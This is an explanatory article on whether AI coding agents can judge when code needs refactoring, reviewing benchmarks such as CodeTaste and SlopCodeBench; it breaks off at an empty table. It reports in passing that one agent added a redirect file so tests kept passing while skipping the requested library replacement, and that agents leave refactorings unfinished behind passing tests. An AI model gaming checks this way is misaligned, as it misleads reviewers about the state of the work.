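# Whether AI coding agents can judge when code needs refactoring, and how much human supervision they need

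## What refactoring is and what judging the need for it involves

Refactoring means changing the internal structure of a program without changing its observable behaviour. A programmer might split a long function in two, give a variable a clearer name or merge two copies of the same code. Martin Fowler, who wrote a 1999 book on the subject, says the aim is to make software "easier to understand and cheaper to modify". He reserves the term for a series of small steps that each leave the program working. Fixing a bug or adding a feature changes behaviour, so neither counts as refactoring, even if the programmer tidies the code at the same time.

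Language models now do some of this work. A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits them and runs commands in a loop until it ends the task. Examples include OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Cursor. *Agentic Refactoring* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes such tools as able to plan, carry out and test complex programming tasks with minimal human intervention. An agent often submits its work as a pull request, a proposed set of changes that someone reviews before merging it into the project. How closely people need to supervise an agent depends partly on whether it can tell which code needs refactoring and which is better left alone.

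Maintainability is how easily people can understand, change and extend code later. Technical debt is the extra future work that comes from leaving code in a poor structure. A code smell is a visible feature of code, such as duplication or a very long function, that suggests a design problem but doesn't prove there is one. *What Is Code Refactoring?*, a guide from OpenHands, which makes coding agents, treats a smell as a reason to look closer. Sun, Ståhl and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Autonomous Refactoring*, point out that besides code smells, technical debt includes architectural problems and technological gaps, many of which static analysis (automatic inspection of code without running it) cannot fully reveal.

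### A small example

The Python function below works out a delivery charge. It adds up the weight of the physical items in an order, skipping the digital ones, and then picks a price.

```python
def shipping_cost(order):
    weight = 0
    for item in order.items:
        if not item.is_digital:
            weight += item.weight
    if weight == 0:
        return 0
    if order.is_express:
        return 10 + 2 * weight
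    return 5 + weight
```

Extract Method, a very common refactoring, moves a block of code into its own function and leaves a call in its place. Here the block is the loop that adds up the weight.

```python
def shipping_cost(order):
    weight = physical_weight(order)
    if weight == 0:
        return 0
    if order.is_express:
        return 10 + 2 * weight
    return 5 + weight

def physical_weight(order):
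    weight = 0
    for item in order.items:
        if not item.is_digital:
            weight += item.weight
    return weight
```

Every order costs the same as before, but the cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a function, has changed. For simple code like this, it equals the number of places where execution can branch, including loops, plus one. The original has a loop and three `if` statements, so its complexity is 5. Now `shipping_cost` has two `if` statements and `physical_weight` has a loop and an `if`, so each has a complexity of 3. The most complex function has dropped from 5 to 3, but the total across the file has risen from 5 to 6 because every function starts at one. We can't tell from either number whether the change was worth making. Some readers will like the new name, while others will dislike jumping between two functions to follow ten lines of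 arithmetic.

Even a change this small can go wrong. Fowler notes in *Refactoring* that a programmer who extracts a method by hand has to handle the local variables. The pricing code still needs `weight`, so the new function must return it. If the programmer forgets the return statement, every call to `shipping_cost` crashes. Any test that prices an order would catch this mistake, which is why Fowler wants a good set of tests before anyone refactors by hand.

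### When developers refactor

Suppose the warehouse now wants the parcel's weight printed on its label. In the original version, the sum is inside the pricing function, so a programmer would have to copy the loop or extract it first. *Workflows of Refactoring* (Fowler, 2014) calls extracting it first "preparatory refactoring". Kent Beck's formula for it is "make the change easy, then make the easy change" (*An example of preparatory refactoring*, 2015).

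Programmers also find code to refactor while working on something else. They may come across messy code, or struggle to work out what a block does and then choose a clearer name so that nobody has to work it out again. Fowler advises fixing such things at once if the fix is simple or helps with the current feature. Otherwise, he advises making a note and coming back after finishing the feature. Teams also schedule refactoring as a separate job, sometimes over several months. Fowler accepts that most teams need some of this, but takes it as a bad sign when most of a team's refactoring is scheduled.

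Murphy-Hill, Parnin and Black (2009), in *How We Refactor, and How We Know It*, use two dental terms for these habits. Floss refactoring happens alongside other programming work, and root-canal refactoring is a separate job to repair code that has deteriorated. The researchers inspected 40 commits (saved sets of changes) from developers of the Eclipse programming environment and estimated that 30% of commits mixed refactoring with changes in behaviour, while 3% contained only refactoring. Root-canal refactoring made up 2% of individual refactorings. The sample was small and came from one project. Rêgo (2018), in *Understanding and Improving Batch Refactoring in Software Systems*, found a much higher root-canal share, 31.5% of refactorings. The difference may be partly due to method, since Rêgo's team looked for behaviour changes in the classes that each refactoring touched, while Murphy-Hill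 and colleagues looked across the whole commit. Both studies found that floss refactoring was more common.

Developers sometimes refactor code even when nobody has asked them to. In *Refactoring Runaway*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined the human-written solutions to 128 bug reports and feature requests in Java projects. None of these was primarily a request for refactoring, but 36.72% of the solutions included it. The researchers call this tangled refactoring, meaning restructuring mixed into a change made for another purpose.

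### When poor code is better left alone

Fowler advises refactoring only when the programmer expects faster work later to make up for the time spent. Suppose tidying a module takes three hours and saves twenty minutes on each later change. The team recovers the three hours after nine changes. That takes about two months if developers edit the module every week. If they edit it twice a year, it takes four and a half years, and the team will never recover the time if it plans to delete the module next spring. OpenHands similarly says that messy but stable code can stay as it is, and lists deadlines and throwaway code as other reasons to hold off.

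Refactoring is harder to justify when code lacks tests, because nobody can then easily check that its behaviour stayed the same. Tian and colleagues review earlier studies that linked refactoring by human programmers to new bugs, especially when it rearranged class hierarchies, and that found refactoring involved in 22% of merge conflicts, where two people's edits clash. A programmer can first write tests that record the current behaviour, but the work of writing them then counts against refactoring.

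Some ugly code is also deliberate. Sun and colleagues describe a hypothetical but familiar case in which static analysis flags thousands of smells in a team's code, many of which the team knows about and keeps. One function is deeply nested to keep response time within a limit. Two services contain the same validation code because an earlier attempt to share it caused failures. These reasons may not appear in the code, so a person or model reading only the code would probably recommend the wrong change in both places.

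### The steps of the judgement

Whether an agent can judge the need for refactoring therefore involves several questions. Rêgo divides refactoring into four steps: finding the code to refactor, choosing a refactoring, carrying it out, and checking that the structure improved. An agent working with only partial supervision must also choose the right time to refactor, know where to stop, and report its work accurately. Success at one of these tasks does not guarantee success at another.

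1. Noticing a problem. The agent has to see that `shipping_cost` does two jobs, usually while it is working on something else.
2. Choosing the change. Extracting the loop is one option. Moving the sum into the order class is another, and a better variable name might be enough.
3. Deciding whether to make it now. This turns on the future of the code, the state of its tests and what the person asked for, much of which lies outside the file.
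4. Making it safely. Behaviour has to stay the same everywhere that other code relies on it.
5. Stopping. One tidy function makes its neighbour look untidy, and every further edit is more for a reviewer to read.
6. Reporting accurately. The reviewer needs to know what changed, what the agent tested and what it left undone.

Experiments often cover only some of these. When a researcher gives a model one ugly function and asks for a better version, the experiment tests whether the model can choose a change and make it safely. It doesn't test whether the model can notice the problem or decide whether to fix it now, because the researcher has already done both.

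### Why there is no answer key

A model's judgement about refactoring is hard to grade because no one can state the right decision for each piece of code. Developers disagree about which code has smells, and metrics measure the qualities of interest only indirectly. The work of human developers is also a doubtful standard, because it does poorly when judged by code smells.

Horikawa and colleagues cite the finding that fewer than 10% of refactorings remove smells and over 30% introduce new ones. It comes from *Understanding the impact of refactoring on smells*, in which Cedrim and colleagues (2017) traced 16,566 refactorings through the histories of 23 projects and counted 13 kinds of smell before and after each. The count fell in 9.7% of cases, rose in 33.3% and stayed the same in 57%. Developers left more than 95% of the new smells in place in later commits. Smelly code was involved in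 79.4% of the refactorings, far more than chance would predict, since Rêgo (the same Cedrim, in his doctoral thesis on the study) puts the share of smelly elements in the projects at only 0.3%.

Extract Method did particularly badly, adding smells in 52.1% of 7,517 cases and removing them in 9.1%. Rêgo gives an example from Apache Ant, a software build tool, in which developers split an overlong method in two. The old method became short enough, but the new one was still too long, and two more smells appeared, one in the new method and one in its class. Often the developers had extracted code that belonged in another class but never moved it there.

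The study does not show that people refactor badly, because it has no record of what the developers were trying to do. Other research that Horikawa and colleagues review found that developers refactor mostly because requirements change or to make code more readable and maintainable, and much less often to remove smells. Someone who extracts a loop to reuse it has succeeded even if the number of smells rises. New features in the same commit may also have added some of the smells, but they cannot fully explain the increase, because root-canal refactoring also added more smells than it removed.

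The percentages also depend on how smells and refactorings are counted. In a preliminary study of 25 smaller projects, Rêgo counted five kinds of smell and included method renames, which rarely affect structure, and found that 95.1% of refactorings left the number of smells unchanged. It seems safest to conclude that ordinary human refactoring seldom lowers smell counts and adds smells at least as often as it removes them. Dedicated refactoring efforts can do better. Horikawa and colleagues cite a study of Windows 7 in which one such effort reduced both the dependencies between modules and the defects found after release.

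### Three yardsticks

With no answer key, researchers use three substitutes. One is what developers chose. The researcher takes a project's code from just before a refactoring and checks whether the model picks the same change. The test uses real projects, but it treats one person's decision as the correct one, so a different and equally good change counts as a mistake. Developers also often refactor without mentioning it in their commit messages. Murphy-Hill and colleagues compared 20 commits whose messages contained words associated with refactoring with 20 whose messages did not. They found 63 refactorings in the first group and 112 in the second, so searching the messages for those words would have missed most of the refactorings.

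Metrics take less effort to apply, since a program can count smells, lines or cyclomatic complexity before and after a change and return the same answer every time. But a better score does not necessarily mean better code. `shipping_cost` improved or got worse depending on whether one uses the highest complexity or the total, and a model can keep lowering the highest figure by cutting code into smaller pieces. Sun and colleagues cite evidence that language models do over-divide code in this way, which makes each part simpler but more dependent on the others.

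The remaining measure is how much work later changes to the code take, which comes closest to the purpose of refactoring. *Can Clean New Code reduce Technical Debt Density?* (2020) describes an earlier study in which researchers added new requirements to refactored code and measured the time and lines of code needed to meet them. Such experiments take more effort than counting smells, and their main weakness is that the result depends on which requirements are added. The extracted `physical_weight` function saves work if the next requirement is to print the parcel's weight, but if it is to raise the express charge, both versions need the same one-line edit and the refactoring appears to have achieved nothing.

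## Tests of whether agents choose the refactorings that developers chose

Two studies have used developers' past refactorings to test whether language models pick the same ones. Models worked on single files in the earlier study, while coding agents work on whole projects in CodeTaste, a newer benchmark (a standard set of tasks for comparing models). In both, models did far better when researchers told them what to change than when the models had to work it out for themselves.

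### Finding refactorings in a single file

*An Empirical Study on the Potential of LLMs in Automated Software Refactoring* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, which newer models have long since replaced. The researchers collected 180 refactorings that developers had made in 20 Java projects after April 2023, when GPT-4's training data ended.

When a commit mixes refactoring with other changes, the refactoring may make sense only because of those changes. In one case, a developer removed the normalisation step from `relativizeAndNormalizePath` and renamed the method `relativizePath`. Testing a model on the code from before the commit would be unfair, because the old name was still correct then. The researchers therefore started from the finished code and undid only the refactoring by hand, which left a misleading name for the model to find.

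They then gave each model the whole file and asked it to refactor anything that needed it, or to say that nothing did. GPT-4 found 28 of the 180 refactorings and Gemini found 7. GPT-4 did best at Extract Method, where it found 9 of 20. Neither model found any of the 20 cases in which a developer had split up a large class. Both did worse on longer files.

The researchers then added more help to the prompt.

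| What the prompt contained | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| The file and a general request | 15.6% | 3.9% |
| The kind of refactoring to look for | 52.2% | 21.1% |
| Also the reason for it, with an example | 66.7% | not tested |
| Also only the relevant part of the file | 86.7% | not tested |

GPT-4 could often recognise a problem when told what to look for, but each addition to the prompt left less for it to judge. In the last row, a model looking for a badly named method was given a single method and an example of a name that didn't match its code. Naming the kind of refactoring also led to unnecessary suggestions. GPT-4 proposed 731 refactorings of the requested kinds, and experienced developers judged 230 of them unnecessary.

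Some of the misses were plain mistakes. In Hadoop, a system for processing large amounts of data, a constant called `MAX_CAPACITY` set a minimum, so a developer renamed it `MIN_CAPACITY`. GPT-4 missed the problem with every prompt, and even with the most helpful prompt it described the old name as clear.

GPT-4 did better at carrying out refactorings. When the researchers told it which piece of code to refactor and how, it produced 176 solutions, and the developers who reviewed them rated 63.6% at least as good as the original developer's. But 13 of the 176 changed the program's behaviour or stopped it compiling. To prevent this, the researchers built RefactoringMirror, a program that identifies the refactorings in a model's output and repeats them on the original code with a conventional refactoring tool. It reproduced 94.3% of the models' refactorings and avoided all the buggy changes.

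### How CodeTaste works

*CodeTaste* (Thillen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine learning conference ICML, extended the test to much larger changes. Its benchmark contains 100 refactorings from 87 open-source projects in six programming languages. For each refactoring, developers edited an average of 91.5 files and about 2,600 lines.

The researchers found these refactorings by searching public GitHub records for commits that edited at least 45 files and had messages containing words such as "deduplicate" but not words such as "fix". They then removed documentation changes and extreme outliers in size, and favoured changes that were more than a repetitive search and replace. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, scored the remaining commits on how likely they were to be refactorings. From 640 candidates, the researchers kept the 100 best for which they could run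 the project's tests and write valid scoring rules. This process selects large, deliberate, clearly labelled refactorings, whereas developers do most of their refactoring alongside other work.

An agent could make the same refactoring as the developer without writing the same lines, so CodeTaste scores patterns of code rather than exact lines. A reductive rule describes an old pattern that should disappear, and an additive rule describes a new one that should appear. For example, developers of one JavaScript project replaced a general function for reading shared data with several specialised ones. The reductive rule matches calls to the old function, `useStoreSelector`. The additive rule matches calls to any function whose name starts with `use` and ends with `Store`, so an agent can satisfy it with `useSettingStore` or `useSystemStore`.

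Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the rules from a description of the refactoring and the old code, without access to the new code. A program then checked each rule against both versions. It accepted a reductive rule only if the pattern occurred in the old code and not in the new code, and an additive rule only if the pattern occurred in the new code and not in the old code.

Some additive rules still required arbitrary choices, such as an exact class name, so the researchers had Gemini 3.1 Pro filter them out. A human expert reviewed a sample of 30 rules and agreed with Gemini on 24. Gemini had kept 19 of them, and the expert considered 5 of those too restrictive. CodeTaste therefore probably penalises some reasonable alternatives, but the effect on the total is limited because the average task has 63 reductive rules and only 18 additive ones.

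The main result is an alignment score:

alignment = test result × (rules satisfied ÷ all rules)

The test result is 1 if the project's tests show no regression and 0 if they do. Suppose a task has 15 reductive rules and 5 additive ones, and an agent satisfies 12 of the reductive rules and 2 of the additive ones. It has satisfied 14 of the 20 rules, so it scores 0.70, or 0 if its changes cause a test regression. The developer's own version always scores 1, and unchanged code scores 0.

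An agent satisfies a reductive rule only if it removes every instance of the old pattern from the project, while a single instance of the new pattern is enough to satisfy an additive rule.

Each refactoring appears in two versions. In the Instructed Track, the agent receives a detailed description of the change, averaging 1,921 characters. In the Open Track, it receives only a focus area, such as "Improve internal organization and naming". These prompts average 38 characters, and the researchers checked by hand that none revealed the refactoring. In both tracks the agent can read and edit the code and run the tests, but it cannot access the project's later history.

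The Open Track also has three modes. In direct mode, the agent starts editing at once. In plan mode, it writes a plan and then carries it out in a separate run. In oracle mode, it writes five plans. Sonnet 4.5, which has the full description of the developer's refactoring, picks the plan closest to that refactoring, and the agent carries it out.

### How the agents scored

The researchers tested five models, each in a coding agent such as Codex or Claude Code. The table gives their average alignment scores.

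| Model | Detailed instructions | Focus area, direct | Focus area, plan | Focus area, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 69.6% | 7.9% | 15.1% | 20.6% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Mini | 34.4% | 7.2% | 9.8% | 4.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32.1% | 6.2% | 10.7% | 10.1% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 30.5% | 7.0% | 3.4% | 7.4% |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | 10.7% | 2.0% | 2.1% | 2.2% |

With detailed instructions, GPT-5.2 led mostly because it broke less code. Sonnet 4.5 satisfied 67% of the rules, but only 43% of its attempts passed the tests, compared with 76% for GPT-5.2. In the cases the researchers examined, Sonnet 4.5 often ran search-and-replace commands across many files at once, while GPT-5.2 edited files individually. Editing files individually cost more, with an average of $5.17 per task for GPT-5.2 and $3.46 for Sonnet 4.5.

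GPT-5.2's lead almost vanished in direct mode, where it had to choose the refactoring itself. Four of the five models scored between 6% and 8%, too close to rank given margins of error of about 4 percentage points. Scores dropped because the agents mostly left the developer's refactoring undone. They would have satisfied only 7% to 12% of the rules even if test failures had not counted against them. Every model passed the tests more often than it had with detailed instructions (87% of tasks for GPT-5.2), so broken code doesn't explain the drop.

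Planning first nearly doubled GPT-5.2's score and improved Sonnet 4.5's, but it halved MiniMax M2.7's. The average gain across the five models was only about 2 points. GPT-5.2's two scores have overlapping margins of error, so its gain is somewhat uncertain.

Planning seems to have made GPT-5.2's changes larger but not more accurate. The average change grew from 632 lines to 1,672, but the share of changed lines that matched a rule stayed at about 16%, compared with 48.5% for the developers' own changes. The planning prompt also included an instruction to explore the code in depth, so the benefit may have come from that as much as from writing a plan.

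In oracle mode, GPT-5.2 reached 20.6%, which suggests that its five plans sometimes included one closer to the developer's choice than its single plan had been. Sonnet 4.5 did not benefit. When the researchers added its plan from plan mode to the other five and repeated the selection, the estimated share of rules satisfied recovered from 17.3% to 21.7%. Sonnet 4.5 probably wrote worse plans when it had to write five. An agent working alone has no judge with access to the answer, but a person who approves plans could do a similar job if they already have a good idea of what they want.

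### What the agents did instead

Thillen and colleagues compared a sample of changes by GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 with the developers' changes. The agents sometimes fixed an obvious detail and ignored the wider problem. They also used workarounds to avoid long jobs, broke code with careless replacements, or worked on a different part of the system.

One example of agents fixing details comes from Mockito, a Java testing library. Its developers had split one large package into five smaller ones and renamed several core classes. Given the prompt "Improve internal organization and naming", both agents corrected misspelled class names and left the structure alone. They made similarly superficial changes in plan mode. GPT-5.2 created the five packages only in oracle mode, when it updated more than 60 files. It still satisfied only 22.5% of the rules because it had not renamed the classes.

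GPT-5.2 used a workaround on AWS CLI, the command-line tool for Amazon's cloud services. The tool's tests used an outside library to create stand-ins for parts of the program, and the developers replaced it with an equivalent that comes with Python. This meant updating 178 test files. In direct mode, GPT-5.2 changed none of them and instead added a small file that redirected the old imports to the new library. The tests still worked, but they kept the old imports. When GPT-5.2 planned first, it updated the test files and satisfied 60.9% of the rules.

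In Bytebase, a database management tool, both agents chose the wrong refactoring. The prompt was "Refactor routing system". The developers had mainly standardised route names in the web interface, but Sonnet 4.5 reorganised the server's routing and GPT-5.2 removed an old method from the web interface. Both scored 0, and planning did not help.

The agents did much better with gqlgen, a Go library. The prompt was "Modernize type declarations across the codebase", and the developers had replaced `interface{}` with its newer equivalent, `any`. In direct mode, GPT-5.2 satisfied all the rules and Sonnet 4.5 satisfied 93.3% of them.

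### Whether low alignment means poor judgement

In the conference summary of *CodeTaste*, Thillen and colleagues conclude that agents "still fall far short of human refactoring judgment". The Mockito and AWS CLI examples give this some support. Correcting a few spelling mistakes is a weak response to a request for better internal organisation, and redirecting old imports avoids most of the work of replacing a library. An experienced reviewer could object to either change without knowing what the developers had done.

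But an agent can also score badly because the prompt is vague. The prompt "Refactor routing system" doesn't mention the names of routes in the web interface, and the server's routing was a reasonable place to look. The researchers also told the agents not to ask for clarification, though a developer given such a short request would probably ask for it first. The prompt for gqlgen left few sensible options, and both agents chose what the developers had chosen. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, GPT-4 also did better when the prompt named the kind of refactoring.

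The researchers did not give the same short prompts to other developers, so it is also unclear how well people would do. They acknowledge that they cannot predict how closely people could realistically match the original developers' choices. If experienced developers also satisfied about a tenth of the rules, the agents' scores would look unremarkable.

In the AWS CLI task, Sonnet 4.5 lost points for a reasonable alternative to the project's convention. In direct mode, it updated 144 of the 178 test files but imported the new library directly instead of through a shared file. It satisfied only 15.6% of the rules, partly because of this choice, and the researchers describe the penalty as "a bit harsh".

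Liu and colleagues found more evidence that models can suggest useful refactorings that developers did not make. GPT-4 and Gemini missed most of the developers' refactorings, but in a sample of 54 responses to the general prompt, the researchers judged 86 of the 112 suggested refactorings (77%) beneficial. These were the researchers' own judgements, though, and a change can improve the code without being worth the time it takes to review.

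Thillen and colleagues accept that agreement with the original developer does not capture every valid decision. They treat small differences between agents as only suggestive, because the benchmark has 100 tasks, and warn against drawing conclusions about particular languages. They also note that language models helped build the benchmark, which may have introduced biases. Sonnet 4.5 wrote the task descriptions and rules and chose between plans. It was also one of the five models tested, although its scores show no obvious advantage.

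CodeTaste also tests what an agent chooses to change, but not whether it can recognize when code needs no change, because all 100 tasks come from places where developers did refactor and every prompt asks for a change. The alignment score doesn't penalize unrelated edits, although the researchers report these separately. Liu and colleagues let models answer that no refactoring was necessary, but every file contained a refactoring to find, so that answer always counted as a miss. An agent could do well on both tests and still restructure code that a team would rather leave alone.

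There is a little evidence on whether agents refactor without being asked. Tian and colleagues found that when agents fixed bugs or added features, no model included refactoring in more than 28.8% of its solutions, compared with 36.7% for developers. The two models that refactored most often were Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both now old. These percentages do not show whether the agents refactored on the right occasions, or what happens if an agent keeps building on code that it should have refactored. A separate benchmark, SlopCodeBench, examines the second question.

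### Newer models and benchmarks

LogicStar's *CodeTaste* leaderboard lists only the five models in the table above, so it provides no evidence about newer ones. Several other benchmarks test refactoring, some with newer models, but their prompts specify the change, so they mostly measure how well an agent can carry it out.

The smaller tests are useful mainly for comparison. *RefactorBench* (2025) has 100 tasks in Python projects, which require editing an average of 4.3 files, and its baseline agent solved at most 35% of them with the easiest instructions. *SWE-Refactor* (2026) has 1,099 refactorings from 18 Java projects, but most involve a single file. Thillen and colleagues report that GPT-5.1 Codex already scores 75% on it.

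In *SWE-Bench ProMax*, Shi, Xu and colleagues (2026) set harder tasks. They selected 170 refactorings in seven languages, averaging 11.5 files each, and wrote a precise description of each one. They also removed tests that would reject a correct solution or check for something the description didn't mention. The best model solved 41.2% of the tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 38.8% at an average of $4.77 per task, and GLM-5, a model that anyone can download, solved 36.5% at $0.24.

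*SWE Atlas* tested more recent models on 70 refactoring tasks that state which code to extract, combine or reorganise. Software engineers wrote the tasks for Scale AI, a company that produces training data and evaluations for AI developers. To solve a task, an agent has to pass the project's tests and meet a list of requirements, which a language model checks. Claude Fable 5 solved 54.8% of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 48.6% and GPT-5.5 44.8%, each with a margin of error of about 7 points. On a random sample of 30 tasks, the score for successive Claude Opus models rose from under 20% to 45% in eight months.

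Agents have clearly become better at carrying out refactorings, so CodeTaste's results with detailed instructions probably understate what current models can do. Agents may also have become better at choosing refactorings, but these benchmarks cannot show whether they have. In the refactoring part of SWE Atlas, 64% of tasks even specify the interface, meaning the names and form of the functions that the finished code must provide to the rest of the program.

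Many of the remaining failures are refactorings that agents left unfinished. Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues found in *SWE Atlas* that every model would have scored between 60% and 80% if passing the tests had been the only requirement. Agents often moved code into a shared module but left the old copy behind, or failed to update every part of the project that used it. Shi and colleagues similarly found that failed attempts changed fewer files than the developers had. Reviewers therefore can't rely on passing tests to show that a refactoring is complete, because a program can still work correctly with duplicate code left in it.

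## Tests in which agents build on their own earlier code

Every prompt in CodeTaste was a request for refactoring, but developers more often have to decide whether to restructure code before adding a feature. Researchers can put an agent in the same position by giving it a series of feature requests for a program it wrote itself, without mentioning the code's structure. If the agent never restructures anything, it has to fit each new feature into code it wrote for a simpler purpose.

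### How SlopCodeBench works

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) contains 36 programming problems, each split into three to eight stages called checkpoints, for a total of 196 checkpoints. At the first checkpoint, the agent writes a program from scratch. At each later one, it receives new requirements and extends its own program. It starts every checkpoint in a fresh session with no record of the earlier conversation, so it can learn about its past decisions only by reading the code.

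One problem, `code_search`, asks for a command-line tool that searches source files. Its five checkpoints add requirements in this order:

1. Search Python files for exact text or for regular expressions, which describe patterns of characters.
2. Search JavaScript and C++ files as well.
3. Search for patterns in the structure of code, with placeholders for the parts that vary.
4. Select matches with more detailed rules and fix them automatically.
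5. Search Go, Rust and Java files.

An agent can't know at checkpoint 1 that other languages will follow, so it is reasonable to write code for Python alone. The decision is harder at checkpoint 2, when the agent can either refactor, separating the code for each language from the search code, or add a branch wherever the languages differ. Adding branches is quicker, but at checkpoint 5 the agent has to find all those places again and add three more languages to each.

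The specifications describe only the program's commands, inputs and outputs, and leave the internal design to the agent. The agent never sees the tests, because they might reveal how to organise the program. The tests cover the main behaviour, less obvious cases and errors. Each checkpoint repeats all the tests from earlier ones.

Orlanski and colleagues tested 15 models, all writing Python. Their standard prompt told the agent to write a program that fully meets the specification and added, "That is all you need to do." An agent that restructured its code would therefore do so on its own initiative.

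### Measuring erosion and verbosity

When agents extend a program, they tend to add logic to existing functions instead of spreading it across new ones. The researchers call the result structural erosion. To measure it, they first give each function a mass, which depends mainly on its cyclomatic complexity and less on its length:

mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the share of the program's total mass that belongs to functions with a complexity above 10:

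erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 ÷ mass of all functions

Suppose a program has three functions.

| Complexity | Lines | Mass |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 4 × 4 = 16 |
| 6 | 25 | 6 × 5 = 30 |
| 12 | 36 | 12 × 6 = 72 |

Only the largest function has a complexity above 10, so erosion is 72 ÷ 118, or 0.61. If the agent adds its next few features to that function, the function might reach a complexity of 20 and a length of 100 lines. Its mass would then be 200, and erosion would rise to 200 ÷ 246, or 0.81. If the agent instead split the original function into two, with complexities of 6 and 7, erosion would fall to 0.

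The rise to 0.81 reflects a real problem, but the score would fall to 0 whether the agent had split the old function into two sensible ones or cut it in half at an arbitrary line. The agent could also lower the score from 0.61 to 0.40 without touching the largest function, by adding ten trivial functions, each 9 lines long with a complexity of 2. Low erosion therefore doesn't show that an agent has refactored well, though high erosion across many programs is good evidence that agents keep adding to complicated functions.

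The second metric, verbosity, is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 wasteful patterns, such as a variable used only once. The researchers drew these patterns from verbose code they had observed, best practice and common complaints on social media. Because they chose the patterns with agents' habits in mind, the metric may detect wasteful code written by agents better than wasteful code written by people.

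### How the agents' code changed

No model passed every checkpoint of any problem. The table shows results for seven of the 15 models with the standard prompt.

| Model | All tests passed | New tests passed | Core tests passed | Average erosion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 28.1% | 66.8% | 0.49 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 11.2% | 26.0% | 60.7% | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.7% | 23.5% | 62.8% | 0.51 |
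| Kimi K2.6 | 10.7% | 18.9% | 51.0% | 0.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.7% | 20.9% | 67.3% | 0.75 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.2% | 20.9% | 65.8% | 0.76 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 2.0% | 4.1% | 28.1% | 0.73 |

The agents usually got the main behaviour right but failed on details. They also left earlier requirements unmet. GPT-5.5 passed all the new tests at 28.1% of checkpoints, but in nearly half of those cases its program failed a test from an earlier checkpoint.

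Erosion rose during 77% of runs and verbosity during 75.5%. Between the first checkpoint and the last, the average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 grew from 3.6 to 23.7, and the average complexity of the most complex function grew from 27.5 to 69. Programs gain complicated functions as they grow, but erosion is a share of the total, so it rises only if complicated functions grow faster than the rest of the program.

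Claude Opus 4.7's code for `forge`, a command-line tool for managing computing resources, is a clear example. At checkpoint 1, its `main` function had 38 lines and a complexity of 13, and it used Python's standard library to read command-line options. By checkpoint 8, the function had 240 lines and a complexity of 92. Opus 4.7 had replaced the library with its own loop, in which each of seven options had two branches, one for the form `--role admin` and one for `--role=admin`. The 14 branches followed the same template, but Opus 4.7 never moved it into a shared function, which a reviewer could object to without knowing the code's erosion score.

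Orlanski's *Coding Agents Are Lazy Patchers* describes this as a general habit of copying and pasting instead of refactoring when requirements change. The benchmark results fit that description. Duplicated code grew by 96% over the course of a problem as agents kept repeating code they could have shared, while the density of the other wasteful patterns barely changed.

### Comparison with human projects

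To see whether human code declines in the same way, Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 open-source Python projects, from hobby projects to major frameworks. They sampled up to 30 commits from each project's history.

| | Agents | Human projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Share in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |
| Share in which verbosity rose | 75.5% | 68% |
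| Rise in erosion per step | 0.026 | 0.005 |
| Rise in verbosity per step | 0.014 | 0.002 |

Human projects also tend to become more verbose with time, so the agents differ from them mainly in how fast it happens. A project's popularity made little difference to its erosion. Some recent human commits probably include AI-written code, but this can't have affected the averages much, because median erosion rose by only 0.014 after January 2024 in projects with enough commits before and after that date.

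The agents and the developers were doing different work, however. The agents wrote new programs to changing specifications, while many of the human projects had been through years of maintenance. Each step gave an agent a whole set of new requirements, whereas a step in a human project was the interval between two sampled commits, which might contain one small fix or hundreds of changes. The developers also had tests and often had reviewers, and nobody had told them that they only needed to meet the specification. A fairer comparison would have developers work through the same 36 problems with the same prompt. The figures show that agents working alone produce code unlike that of maintained projects, but how much of the difference comes from poor judgement will be unclear until someone makes that comparison.

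### Asking for cleaner code

The researchers also tried two prompts in which they asked for better code. In the "anti-slop" prompt, they told agents to avoid oversized functions, long chains of `if` and `else`, unnecessary checks and similar faults. In the "plan-first" prompt, they told agents to plan the work, write a simple solution, make sure it was correct, and then refactor it. This prompt also listed many of the same faults to avoid.

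| Model | Prompt | Erosion | Verbosity | All tests passed | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Standard | 0.64 | 0.46 | 11.2% | $0.66 |
| | Anti-slop | 0.42 | 0.31 | 11.2% | $0.73 |
| | Plan-first | 0.55 | 0.40 | 8.2% | $0.68 |
| GPT-5.4 | Standard | 0.51 | 0.33 | 10.7% | $0.72 |
| | Anti-slop | 0.28 | 0.24 | 9.2% | $0.90 |
| | Plan-first | 0.39 | 0.30 | 9.7% | $0.83 |
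| GPT-5.5 | Standard | 0.49 | 0.32 | 14.8% | $1.51 |
| | Anti-slop | 0.21 | 0.21 | 9.2% | $1.68 |
| | Plan-first | 0.29 | 0.25 | 8.2% | $1.61 |

Average erosion was between 34% and 58% lower with the anti-slop prompt. For GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, it was below the human average of 0.34.

But both prompts mostly improved the code that agents wrote at the start. Quality then declined at about the same rate as without the prompts. The only exception was GPT-5.4 with the anti-slop prompt, whose code was better at the end than at the start. Neither prompt helped any model pass all the tests more often, and both raised costs.

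The wording of the prompts may explain some of this. From checkpoint 2 on, the anti-slop prompt also told agents to focus only on adding the new features, which discourages them from restructuring existing code. The plan-first prompt had no such line and explicitly asked for refactoring, yet it reduced erosion less in all three models. One likely reason is that the anti-slop prompt banned "god functions" (functions that do too much), which the erosion metric detects. Naming a specific fault seems to have worked better than asking for refactoring in general, though two prompts are too few to be sure.

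### Results from newer models

Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, a leaderboard run by one of the project's funders, includes several newer models.

| Model | Effort setting | All tests passed | Core tests passed | Erosion | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
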